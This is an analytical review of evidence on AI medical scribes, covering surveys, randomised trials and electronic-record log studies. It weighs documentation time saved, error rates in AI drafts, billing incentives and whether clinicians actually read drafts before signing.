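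One researcher's conversations can't show how common this view is, but surveys of executives are consistent with it. For *AI in revenue cycle is delivering results across healthcare*, Crosson, Greenwald and colleagues, consultants at Oliver Wyman, surveyed more than 200 decision-makers. Respondents ranked ambient documentation with automated coding among the investments they thought they would not regret. The survey was about billing and collection, so it couldn't show whether respondents cared more about relief. In the survey that Fierce Healthcare describes, more than half of the health systems that could measure a return on their AI tools reported at least double their money, but that result excludes systems that couldn't measure a return.

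Vendors have moved in the same direction. The Peterson Health Technology Institute counted about 60 companies selling scribes in early 2025 and found that their early products differed little, which pushed companies to add other features, especially for billing. DeepScribe added automatic coding of visit levels, and Commure gave its scribe away to organisations that bought its billing tools. Trang reports Suki's claim that its software can raise revenue by $1,688 per user per month, or about $20,000 a year. That is roughly eight to eleven times the price that ASPE cites for a scribe. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of about $3,000 a year per doctor at one academic centre.

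Revenue can shape the draft itself. Ochsner Health, a health system in Louisiana, noticed that patients looked less sick on paper after visits in which the doctor used a scribe, which can lower payment under risk adjustment. It asked DeepScribe for real-time prompts that would help doctors document specific diagnoses, and DeepScribe agreed to develop them. Ochsner found the missing diagnoses because it was tracking a measure tied to its income, and that measure would not reveal an invented normal heart examination.

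### Surveys on burnout

The best-known evidence that AI scribes ease burnout and paperwork is *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), which surveyed clinicians at six American health systems in 2024, before they used a scribe and again after 30 days. The share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, and clinicians also reported less mental effort on notes and less after-hours documentation.

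The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the software. Digital health leaders at each system recruited volunteers, who may have hoped for good results. People also tend to seek help when they are under unusual strain, and some would have felt better a month later anyway. The fall in burnout amounts to about 34 people, far fewer than the 188 of 451 enrolled clinicians whom the researchers left out of the analysis. If those who disliked the scribe were less likely to return the second survey, the real improvement was smaller. The study also covered only 30 days, so it can't show whether the improvement would last if employers asked for more visits.

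Health systems' own surveys report larger effects, partly because they appear to express them as proportions of the starting level. Mass General Brigham told the Peterson taskforce that burnout fell by 40% in a six-week pilot with 223 responses, and MultiCare reported a fall of 63%. On the same basis, the six-system study found a fall of about 25%. *The Impact of AI Scribes on Streamlining Clinical Documentation*, a systematic review, includes a study in which clinicians felt they spent less time on documentation but burnout did not change significantly. Most of these surveys point towards some relief, but without comparison groups they can't show how much.

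### Time saved and time felt

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), in the *American Journal of Managed Care*, compared doctors' impressions with computer logs at the University of California, San Francisco, among doctors who had chosen to use a scribe. In a survey about three months after they started, 86.5% of the 252 respondents said the tool reduced the time they spent on documentation. The researchers also compared each doctor's logs from the 12 weeks before adoption with logs from 12 weeks of use, starting after a one-month adjustment period.

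The doctors were right as a group, since average time on notes fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled clinic hour. But the link between a doctor's answer and her own savings was too weak to distinguish from chance. In the researchers' model, a doctor whose logged time had not changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe had significantly reduced it, compared with 43% for a doctor who had saved 20 minutes per clinic hour.

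The researchers suggest that some doctors feel they have saved time because they no longer have to keep the details of the visit in their heads. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't free any time. Most of the measured time savings came from doctors who had been slow at writing notes. If an employer relied on the survey and added a visit to every doctor's schedule, doctors who had saved almost no time would get one too. Reading the AI's drafts is one of the few parts of their work that those doctors could shorten without anyone noticing.

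The logs also can't show whether doctors saved time by typing less or by checking less, because they combine reading, editing and writing into one total.

### How often clinicians sign without reading

No sound survey appears to cover how often clinicians sign AI drafts without reading them in full. Blease and colleagues came closest by asking the 141 GPs in their survey who used scribes about errors and corrections. Of these, 41% said they corrected nearly all their AI notes, and 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. As with edit rates, few corrections could mean accurate software or unread drafts. Almost half the users said they found mistakes in 10% to 30% of the documentation, but people who skim will find fewer mistakes. British practices receive much of their money as a fixed sum per registered patient, so their answers are weak evidence about fee-for-service.

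Clinicians' own accounts show that some check the AI's notes. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, one clinician wrote, "I still review every note". *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* found that editing and proofreading sometimes used up the time the tool had saved. Neither paper shows how common checking is, and clinicians who sign unread notes have good reason not to say so in a survey, because they would be admitting that some of their attestations were false. Even honest doctors might misjudge how much they read, given how poorly the UCSF doctors judged their own time.

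Buyers still depend on clinicians to review the notes. Health system leaders told the Peterson taskforce that they could largely reduce or accept the risk of errors, partly because of this review. Daniel Yang, who oversees AI at Kaiser Permanente, gave KFF Health News the same reason for accepting an imperfect tool. In the same article, the physician Robert Wachter objected, "Humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time."

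The Peterson report also lists measures for judging whether a scribe works, including time spent on notes, average visit level and the percentage of the AI's note that the clinician keeps. None of them records whether the clinician read the draft. If a doctor signed every note without reading it, the percentage kept would be 100%, which would make the software look excellent.

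## Controlled trials: time saved and errors missed

Two American trials randomly assigned which clinicians received a scribe, or when, which provided the comparison that most surveys of scribe users lack. These trials give the best estimates of the time saved. In other experiments, researchers gave people wrong advice from an AI system to see whether they would notice, and in a few they varied how much participants earned for correct answers.

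### Trials that assigned scribes at random

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties. Roughly a third received Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third received a rival product, Nabla, and the rest wrote notes as usual. Over two months, doctors with Nabla cut their time in notes by 9.5% relative to doctors without a scribe. Doctors with DAX cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily have been chance. The trial doesn't show that Nabla is the better product, because the plausible ranges overlap. Nabla's effect could be anywhere from a 1.8% to a 17.2% saving, and DAX's could be anywhere from a 9.4% saving to a 5.9% increase.

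Doctors turned Nabla on in 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%, so these averages include many notes that doctors wrote without the tools. If all of Nabla's saving came from the visits in which doctors used it, those notes took about a third less time. Nabla would probably save less time in other visits, since doctors likely picked the ones that suited it.

Doctors using either product also reported less strain. Their scores on a 400-point task-load scale fell by about 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, relative to the control group. DAX users reported at least as much relief as Nabla users although their notes took almost as long as before, which fits the UCSF finding that doctors judge their own time savings poorly. Users of both tools said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", but they could report only the ones they noticed.

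The University of Wisconsin trial gave all 66 clinicians a scribe made by Abridge, in three groups that started at different times, in random order (Afshar and Baumann, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Abridge did not fund the trial. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that over 24 weeks, clinicians with the scribe spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less a day on notes, and their scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14, which was not significant. Work outside office hours fell by half an hour a day, but when the researchers removed the top 3% of observations, the fall shrank to 0.19 hours and was no longer significant.

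The Wisconsin researchers also had professional coders read 6,110 notes, half of them drafted by the scribe, and score from 0 to 10 how well each note supported the diagnosis codes on the bill. The AI-drafted notes averaged 6.87 and the others 5.94. But the coders compared each note with the bill rather than with the visit, so an invented symptom could have raised the score as much as a real one. To assess the quality of the notes, the researchers used a language model, which rated a sample of 7,966 notes at an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. Neither score measures how closely the clinicians read the drafts.

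After the trial, the health system extended the software to 556 clinicians and cut the number using an older virtual scribe service from 250 to 35, which saved $4.4 million. An employer that recovers the software's cost this way has less reason to fill the freed time with extra visits.

The two trials don't settle how much time scribes save. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis from August 2026, rates the certainty of the time savings as low. Its pooled estimate is compatible with both a large saving and a moderate increase in time.

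### Reading time in a mock clinic

Computer logs mix typing with reading, but cameras can separate them. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine primary care doctors in a mock clinic in Toronto, with research team members playing the patients. Each doctor wrote up two visits by hand and two from an AI draft. For the AI visits, the researchers told the doctors to review the draft, paste it into the record and make any edits they thought necessary. Documentation took 36.3% of the visit without the AI scribe and 11.2% with it, a relative fall of 69%.

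In this study, documentation meant typing, handwriting and pasting, so the 69% leaves out reading. With the scribe, the time between the end of the conversation and the finished note rose from 155 seconds to 209, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Scrolling time rose from 10 seconds to 40. The researchers suggest that doctors spent the extra time reviewing and editing the draft, which also took about 29 seconds to appear. Doctors no longer typed while the patient talked, but when they reviewed the draft as instructed, the whole visit still lasted about 14 minutes, compared with 15 without the scribe, a difference well within chance.

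The study was small, and the visit without a scribe always came first in each pair, so practice may have made the software look better than it was. The doctors also had no other patients waiting. Even so, the results suggest that proper review takes longer than the two minutes assumed in the earlier calculation. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on voice technology in health care, cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At $3 a minute, that would cost the doctor in that calculation $13.50 a note. With an average loss of $200 from each serious error, reading the drafts would be worth her time only if at least about 7% of them contained one.

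### Errors in the drafts

The drafts in some studies contained far more errors than that. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI systems invented material in 1.47% of note sentences, and that 44% of those inventions could cause major harm if uncorrected. At that rate, 100 notes of 30 sentences each would contain about 19 potentially harmful inventions. Omissions were more common. The systems left out relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences, and about one omission in six could cause major harm. When several AI scribe products wrote up the same visit, only 35.8% of their statements agreed.

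UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a blinded comparison by researchers at the Veterans Health Administration. They recorded five acted primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the recordings. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing which were which. According to UW Medicine, which is part of the University of Washington, the study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 17 April 2026. Its lead author, Ashok Reddy, works at the university. TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* instead places the study in *JAMA Network Open* and credits the University of Virginia.

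The clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI scribes' in all five cases. The gap was widest for a back pain visit, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. The scores were 42.2 to 34.8 for chest pain and 38.4 to 32.8 for heart failure, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The scribes did especially badly when the recording had background noise or a speaker wore a mask.

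Other comparisons have favoured the software or come out nearly even. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found that AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6, in 18 pairs from real outpatient appointments. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, by employees of the vendor Suki, found physicians' notes only modestly better. The way the human notes were written may explain part of the disagreement. In the veterans study, clinicians wrote for researchers from a recording and probably took more care than a doctor does between patients.

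In the 18 pairs, the AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate, scoring 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. Errors in a well-organised note are easy to miss. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, told TechTarget about a patient who had said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The scribe wrongly inferred that she was a vegetarian. Omissions are harder to spot, because the doctor has to remember something that isn't on the page.

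Careful review can remove most errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition mostly gets words wrong, and a reader can often spot a wrong word from its sentence. Notes that summarise a whole conversation may be harder to correct. The veterans study scored only raw drafts, and Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow quoted in The Hospitalist, said no research had examined the edited notes that go into patients' charts.

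### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can plant errors to measure how many of them people miss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

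Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The theory of rational checking predicts close attention when 30% of the advice is bad, but these radiologists didn't know the error rate and had just seen ten good suggestions in a row. A doctor whose scribe has produced a month of clean notes is in a similar position.

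*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without help. It also reports that showing people the system's reasons doesn't reliably protect them and sometimes makes them trust a wrong answer more. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested physicians who first diagnosed a case alone and then saw a language model's answer. When that answer was biased, their second diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning before a third attempt didn't help. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers poorly, so some of them seem to have doubted the model without finding the right diagnosis.

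These results may overstate how often doctors would miss errors in their own notes, which they can check against their memory of the visit. But they may also understate it, because the radiologists in the experiment only had to judge the images, while a doctor signing notes in the evening usually has other work waiting.

Drafts of other documents are closer to clinical notes. Some record systems now draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through online portals. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that these drafts can contain errors and unnecessary details, which leave doctors with more editing. This finding gives little indication of how many errors doctors overlook.

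In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), participants looked for problems in generative AI systems and wrote reports on them. Some had a tool that drafted the reports, which they could submit without editing. Of 160 reports from sessions with the tool, participants submitted 150 without changing a word. The median report from these sessions was 52 words long, against 16 in the comparison group. One participant said, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it." Participants may still have read the reports they didn't edit.

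*Counting the Bandages* (2026) used AI reviewers to test the economics of checking, because a researcher can set the error rate and tell the reviewer what it is. Looking up a line of the draft counted as 3 minutes of the reviewer's time, and missing an error counted as 10 hours. Checking all nine lines was therefore worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. The reviewer did check more as the stated error rate rose, though not in the way the paper's model predicted. It caught 32% of defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. It corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so its misses came from not looking. The paper cautions that these results are not direct evidence about people. The radiologists, for example, had the whole image in front of them and still followed the wrong suggestion.

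### Volunteers under observation

The scribe trials probably observed clinicians when they were most careful. The Wisconsin trial accepted only people willing to use the software and trained them first, and clinicians who know that researchers are studying their notes may read them more closely than usual. The UCLA trial also lasted only two months and took place at a single academic centre, and its researchers acknowledge both limits in UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. If doctors stop reading drafts because months of good ones have earned their trust, a short trial would end before most of them stopped.

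Researchers in both trials randomly assigned the software but not how clinicians were paid. They can therefore attribute the average time saved to the software, but they can't say whether doctors paid by work RVU used that time differently from salaried doctors. An average saving of 22 minutes a day could include some doctors who read every line and others who read almost none.

### Experiments that changed the pay

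Laboratory studies of people working with AI also tend not to compare different ways of paying participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed how studies in 97 papers on human decisions with AI rewarded their participants. Of these papers, 52 mentioned bonuses, which followed various schemes. A difference between the results of two such studies could therefore come from the pay, the task or the participants.

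A few experiments varied the pay. For the most relevant one, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues recruited online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Some worked alone, and others saw research by an AI fact-checker, with a warning that it could be misleading. The researchers offered part of each group a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. They tested the bonus on sentences that were hard for the fact-checker.

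Among people working alone, accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. On the hardest sentences, those the AI fact-checker had got wrong, the bonus seemed to help, with accuracy rising from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely significant difference. People who could see the fact-checker's verdicts still followed the wrong ones, despite the bonus and the warning. All of them had read the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced the problem. People who saw only the evidence the fact-checker had found, without its verdicts, were not misled in this way, with or without the bonus.

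The bonus may have been a weak test of pay. Average accuracy was well below the 80% threshold, so many workers may have thought they couldn't earn it. The bonus did make them slower, which suggests they tried harder. Practice may have mattered more than money. In a later round, workers with more experience of such tasks reached 74.1% on the hard sentences without help.

Pay had clearer effects in the photograph experiment by Holstein and colleagues, where bonuses for independent work sharply reduced how often people accepted the software's label. On photographs that people usually classify better than the software does, a bonus limited to low-confidence labels raised accuracy from about 50% to 57%, while a bonus for every photograph lowered it slightly. People offered the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, finishing an average of 23.6 photographs in the five minutes, against 25.4 without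 a bonus. A clinic that paid for careful review in this way would have to accept fewer visits, at least at first.

*ChatBench* (2025) compared two pilot studies in which people answered questions with and without a chatbot. Only one pilot paid for correct answers. On mathematics questions, average accuracy was higher with payment in 19 of 27 comparisons, though usually only slightly. Since these were separate pilots, something other than pay could have caused the difference.

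All of these participants were doing small online tasks. No experiment appears to have randomly varied what doctors, lawyers or other professionals earn for reviewing AI drafts. The central claim, that paying professionals for visits or signatures leads them to approve work they haven't checked, has therefore not been tested directly. The pay experiments also varied only the reward, not the chance that someone would later check the reviewer's work, which mattered as much as the size of the penalty in the earlier calculation.

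## What electronic record logs show about editing and reading drafts

Electronic record systems log how long a clinician worked in a note, how much they typed and, with some AI scribes, how the signed text differs from the AI's draft. Researchers have used these logs to follow thousands of clinicians in ordinary practice for months at a time. The trials and laboratory studies followed small groups for short periods, and participants often knew they were being studied. The logs don't record reading directly, so researchers have to infer it from the time spent or the words changed.

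### Time saved at five health systems

The largest of these comparisons, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026), followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. It compared the change in each adopter's work with the change among clinicians without a scribe over the same months. This controls for fixed differences between clinicians, such as typing speed, and for trends that affected everyone.

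Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes (about 10%) on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patients. They also saw 0.49 more patients a week. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which could be due to chance. Rotenstein and colleagues priced the visits at Medicare's 2025 rates and estimated that each adopter brought in an extra $167 a month.

These averages include many clinicians who seldom used the software. Only 577 adopters (32%) are known to have used it in at least half their visits, although usage data were missing for another 452. The 577 spent 27.3 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours and saw one more patient a week.

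Total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, so at most a few of the 16.0 minutes saved on documentation went to other tasks there. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have used some of that time to check documentation, answer patients' messages or look at test results, but they didn't measure this. Time spent checking a draft inside the note probably counts as documentation, in which case the 16.0 minutes is the saving after any such checking. A clinician who read every draft closely would then show a smaller saving than one who signed them unread.

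Clinicians used some of the saved time for extra visits. For example, a clinician with 16 scheduled hours a week and 30-minute visits would save about 32 minutes of documentation a week and spend about 15 of them on the additional half-visit. No centre required clinicians to book more patients in return for the scribe, so visits may take up more of the saved time under an employer that did.

The study wasn't randomised, and at four of the five centres clinicians chose whether to adopt. Its estimates are firmest for the first five months, which may be too short to see clinicians' habits change.

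### Words changed before signing

Edit rates, the share of a draft's words that clinicians change before signing, seem closer to a measure of review. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in summer 2024, in which 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor supplied edit rates for 960 of the notes, dividing the number of words the physician added, deleted or replaced by the length of the final note.

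Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in the AI-written notes and left 143 of the 960 notes (14.9%) unchanged. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Specialty explains some of this difference, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat surgery, though the surgery figure comes from only 21 notes.

The physicians also rated the drafts of 356 of their own visits. They found that 18% left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained invented information and 9.3% misused something said during the visit, for example by attributing it to the wrong person. Most of these errors were minor, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan,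 and another wrongly described a patient as having diabetes.

If serious errors were as common in the untouched notes as in the rest, about 8 in every 1,000 notes would have entered the record with one, or about 60 across the whole pilot. The real number could be much lower, because physicians who read their drafts would have corrected the bad ones and left the good ones alone. It could also be higher, because the physicians rated the drafts from memory, a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and nobody compared the drafts with a recording. A physician who missed an error would have rated the draft as clean, so the 94.7% figure depends on the same attention that edit rates are supposed to measure.

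At a 5.3% rate of serious errors, reading would be worth a doctor's time if it took two minutes but not if it took 4.5. By the earlier calculation, a two-minute read is worthwhile when the error rate is above 3%, and a 4.5-minute read when it is above about 7%. Many doctors could therefore have had a self-interested reason to read closely or to skim, depending on how fast they read.

Taylor and colleagues propose that health systems track the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes to spot changes in physicians' vigilance. A sudden rise in unedited notes would be worth investigating, but better software would produce the same rise.

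### Notes with no recorded edits

Far more notes went unedited in a study from Sweden. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Tandem's scribe at Capio, a large health care provider, between April 2024 and October 2025. Of the 376,596 notes in the original data, 138,196 (37%) had no recorded edits, although the paper also gives a figure of about 42%.

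Sanmark and colleagues excluded these notes from their main analysis because they couldn't tell what had happened to them. Conversations with users suggested that some clinicians had accepted the draft as it stood, some had moved it into the medical record and edited it there, and some had abandoned it and written their own. The first group may or may not have read the draft, and the scribe's log missed the second group's edits. Tandem's system records whether a clinician transferred a note, but the researchers did not have that information for individual notes. With it, they could have separated the abandoned drafts from the others.

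For the 236,153 notes with edits, the median editing time was 93 seconds, far below the 4.5 minutes in the simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite. The gap is less alarming than it looks because Sanmark and colleagues measured the time from the first edit to the last. If a doctor read a draft for two minutes and then spent five seconds correcting a dose, the recorded time would be five seconds. If a doctor fixed a word, spent half an hour with a patient and then fixed another word, the recorded time would be half an hour. Clinicians who answered a survey estimated that they spent 4.7 minutes finishing a typical note with the scribe. Some of the difference between that estimate and the logged time could be reading that the log didn't record, but it could also be time spent on prescriptions or referrals, or a poor estimate.

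Editing time didn't fall with experience. The median was 84.0 seconds in clinicians' first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards, and the share of notes left unedited went from about 42% to 41%. If growing trust had led clinicians to check less, editing time would probably have fallen and the share of unedited notes risen. But training before the first recorded note may have already set their habits, and the log would not show whether clinicians kept making the same quick corrections while no longer reading the rest of the note.

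Tandem's software also makes clinicians wait through a review period before they can transfer a note. They therefore can't sign a draft the instant it appears, but they can spend the wait doing something else. People affiliated with Tandem co-wrote the paper, although the researcher who ran the statistics had no tie to the company.

### Editing time in emergency departments

Comparing each clinician's AI notes with her own ordinary notes avoids some of these problems, because her speed and habits affect both. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 164 clinicians in the 14 emergency departments of Inova, a health system in Virginia. The clinicians decided for each note whether to use an AI scribe made by Abridge.

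Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each AI-assisted note but spent about as long editing it. Median editing time was 19.2 minutes for AI-assisted notes and 18.4 for ordinary ones. The median difference within clinicians was about 10 seconds, with a plausible range from a saving of one minute to an increase of about a minute and a half. Clinicians may have used the time they saved on typing to read the drafts, which would be good evidence of review.

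The way Inova measured editing time weakens that conclusion. For ordinary notes, the clock started only after the clinician had written or dictated a first version, so the study compared revising the AI's draft with revising the clinician's own. The log also dropped any stretch of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity, so it could miss time a clinician spent reading a long paragraph without scrolling. Finally, the researchers excluded notes with text but zero seconds of editing as implausible. Some of those may have been logging errors, but a draft that a clinician signed without editing would also show zero seconds.

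In a study by Kashiouris and colleagues, AI notes were finished an average of 3.4 hours sooner for patients admitted to hospital and 6.0 hours sooner for those sent home, which could help clinicians catch errors while they still remember the visit. AI notes were also about half as likely to contain text copied from earlier records. Kashiouris and colleagues did not check whether the notes were accurate, so they can't say whether finishing them earlier led to better corrections.

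### What clinicians change, and why

Edits to a drug dose suggest closer checking than edits to punctuation. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They divided the changes into 713 passages and assigned each to one or more categories.

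Most changes concerned medical facts. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40.0% of the edited passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes of terminology appeared in 11.6%, and of tone or certainty in 7.2%. One clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with a dose in milligrams. Others softened a diagnosis, for example from "due to" to "likely due to". Such changes are hard to make without reading the sentence and thinking about the patient.

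The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't be used to estimate how many clinicians edit. The researchers also had no recordings and didn't verify that the changes were correct. Only 18 of the 314 note sections they studied covered the physical examination, where an invented normal finding would appear. That may be because clinicians seldom let the software draft this section, but it leaves little evidence about whether they delete examinations that never took place.

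The same team then interviewed 30 clinicians, most of them heavy users of Abridge's scribe, about why they edit (*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen described editing to keep the record accurate. One had found a spouse's transplant history in the patient's note, and others had found conversations that belonged to another patient. More clinicians described editing to meet coding, legal or evidentiary standards (25) and to make notes more professional or quicker to read (26).

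Clinicians made some edits for billing. A neurosurgeon added the weeks of physical therapy that an insurer required before approving an operation. Another clinician recorded treatments that she and the patient had discussed and rejected, because the time spent discussing them counted towards the bill. These additions may be accurate and proper, but clinicians have a financial reason to make them. A clinician who looked only for missing billing details could still have a high edit rate.

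The interviews also show that motives are hard to separate. A clinician who writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "not lupus" protects herself from a lawsuit and also states the evidence more accurately. The sample probably leaves out many clinicians who edit little, because it came largely from those who had used the scribe for more than 50 visits and agreed to talk about editing.

### Acceptance and productivity at one large network

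The study closest to the central question, *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), covers both edits and work RVUs. The economists followed 1,868 physicians in an academic network with six hospitals between May 2024 and November 2025. The physicians' contracts typically combined a base salary with a bonus that depended largely on work RVUs. The network gave physicians access to Abridge's scribe at different times without telling them the exact date in advance, so the economists could compare those who already had the scribe with those still waiting for it.

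Fifty-six percent of physicians produced an AI note within a month of gaining access, and nearly all had done so within 14 months. In the notes they kept, physicians left 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged.

Abridge's software also checks its drafts for unsupported statements before the physician sees them. In the company's tests, this check detected 97% of invented or unsupported claims. If it works as well in practice, physicians will see fewer errors, and the theory of rational checking predicts they will read less as a result. The software lets a physician highlight a sentence and see the passage of the transcript behind it. A log of how often physicians do this would be better evidence of checking than an edit rate, but the paper gives no such figures.

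Aslim and colleagues report that, compared with a physician's first month, the share of text accepted without editing was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months and 10.8 points higher after six to twelve. Among primary care physicians, the increase after six to twelve months was 30.5 points. Aslim and colleagues interpret the rise as physicians learning to work with the tool. It also resembles what the economic theory predicts if physicians stop checking as they come to trust the drafts.

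However, these increases don't fit the paper's other results. In its monthly figures, acceptance jumps to about 80% to 85% as soon as physicians gain access and then stays roughly level, so a further rise of 30.5 points would take it above 100%. The calculation probably counts months before physicians had or used the scribe as zero acceptance. If so, part of the apparent rise comes from physicians starting to use it. The paper also reports that experienced physicians rated the notes more favourably, but the variable in its table measures whether they gave a rating at all. The evidence that these physicians checked less over time is therefore weak, and Sanmark and colleagues found no such trend in Sweden.

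The high acceptance rate also excludes most of the drafts. According to the paper, physicians kept only 29% of their AI notes, so they were not approving everything they saw. If kept and discarded notes were equally long, and physicians accepted the average 83% of the text in the notes they kept, about 24% of all the text the AI drafted went into the record unchanged.

But the 29% is uncertain. In the text it is described as a share of recording sessions, while the table lists a yes-or-no measure for each physician and month. Some physicians may also have copied parts of a draft into the record by hand, which might not be logged by the scribe as keeping the draft. Kashiouris and colleagues report that at Inova, which used the same company's software, 13,400 of 17,780 recordings (about 75%) ended in a signed AI note.

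### Do the extra work RVUs add up?

Aslim and colleagues estimate that access to the scribe raised output by about 35 work RVUs per physician per month, from an average of 226.8. They describe this as an increase of about 21% (approximately 20% in the abstract), but 35 is about 15% of 226.8. A 21% increase would be about 48 work RVUs.

The reported changes in visits also seem too small to produce 35 work RVUs. Physicians had five or six more visits a month, and the number of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by about three. At the rates for returning patients, six extra level 4 visits would add 11.5 work RVUs, and moving three existing visits from level 3 to level 4 would add 1.9, for a total of about 13. Even if all six extra visits were level 5 and the three existing visits moved from level 3 to level 5, the total would be about 21. Visits with new patients earn more, but not enough to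 reach 35. The rest could come from procedures or hospital work, which also earn work RVUs, or from an error in one of the estimates.

The estimate is also large compared with those from other centres. Holmgren and colleagues found a gain of 1.81 RVUs a week, according to UCSF, where they did the study. That is about 8 a month, less than a quarter of the 35 estimated here. The estimates for visits are closer. Rotenstein and colleagues found 0.49 extra visits a week, or about two a month, compared with five or six here.

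Aslim and colleagues write that the extra high-level visits reflect care that physicians actually delivered, not higher coding intensity. They argue that the scribe records visits more completely, so physicians can bill correctly for work they used to under-code. That is plausible, and elsewhere they write more cautiously that the shift "need not indicate upcoding". But they didn't compare the billed levels with charts or recordings, so the data fit either explanation. The network keeps recordings for 30 days, which would allow such a comparison for recent visits.

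Three more high-level visits also don't necessarily mean that the mix of visits became more complex. They make up 50% to 60% of the five or six extra visits. If physicians already billed more than 60% of their visits at level 4 or 5, the share of high-level visits would have fallen slightly.

Abridge provided data and administrative support for the research, and the paper opens with a quotation from the company's chief executive. These ties are a reason to want independent checks of the figures that favour the product, though they don't make the findings wrong. Aslim and colleagues have obtained the network's complete medical records and plan a fuller analysis, which could settle some of these questions.

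Every physician in the study worked under broadly similar incentives, so the results can't show whether the bonus made them keep more text or read less. Physicians on a fixed salary might have accepted 83% of the text too.

### Why an edit rate can't measure reading

A doctor's edit rate can be a poor measure of how carefully they reviewed a draft. Suppose one doctor reads a 400-word draft from beginning to end, compares it with what she remembers, finds nothing wrong and signs it. Her edit rate is 0%. A second doctor deletes the opening sentence because he dislikes its style, pastes in his usual follow-up instructions and adds that he reviewed an old test result. He never looks at the physical examination section, so he misses a finding the software made up, yet his edit rate is 15%.

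Comparing the two doctors' averages would not help much, because the first might have shorter, simpler visits that the software drafts well, and the second might work in a specialty whose notes need a particular format. Even one doctor's edit rate can fall for reasons unrelated to reading, such as learning to speak in a way the software transcribes well.

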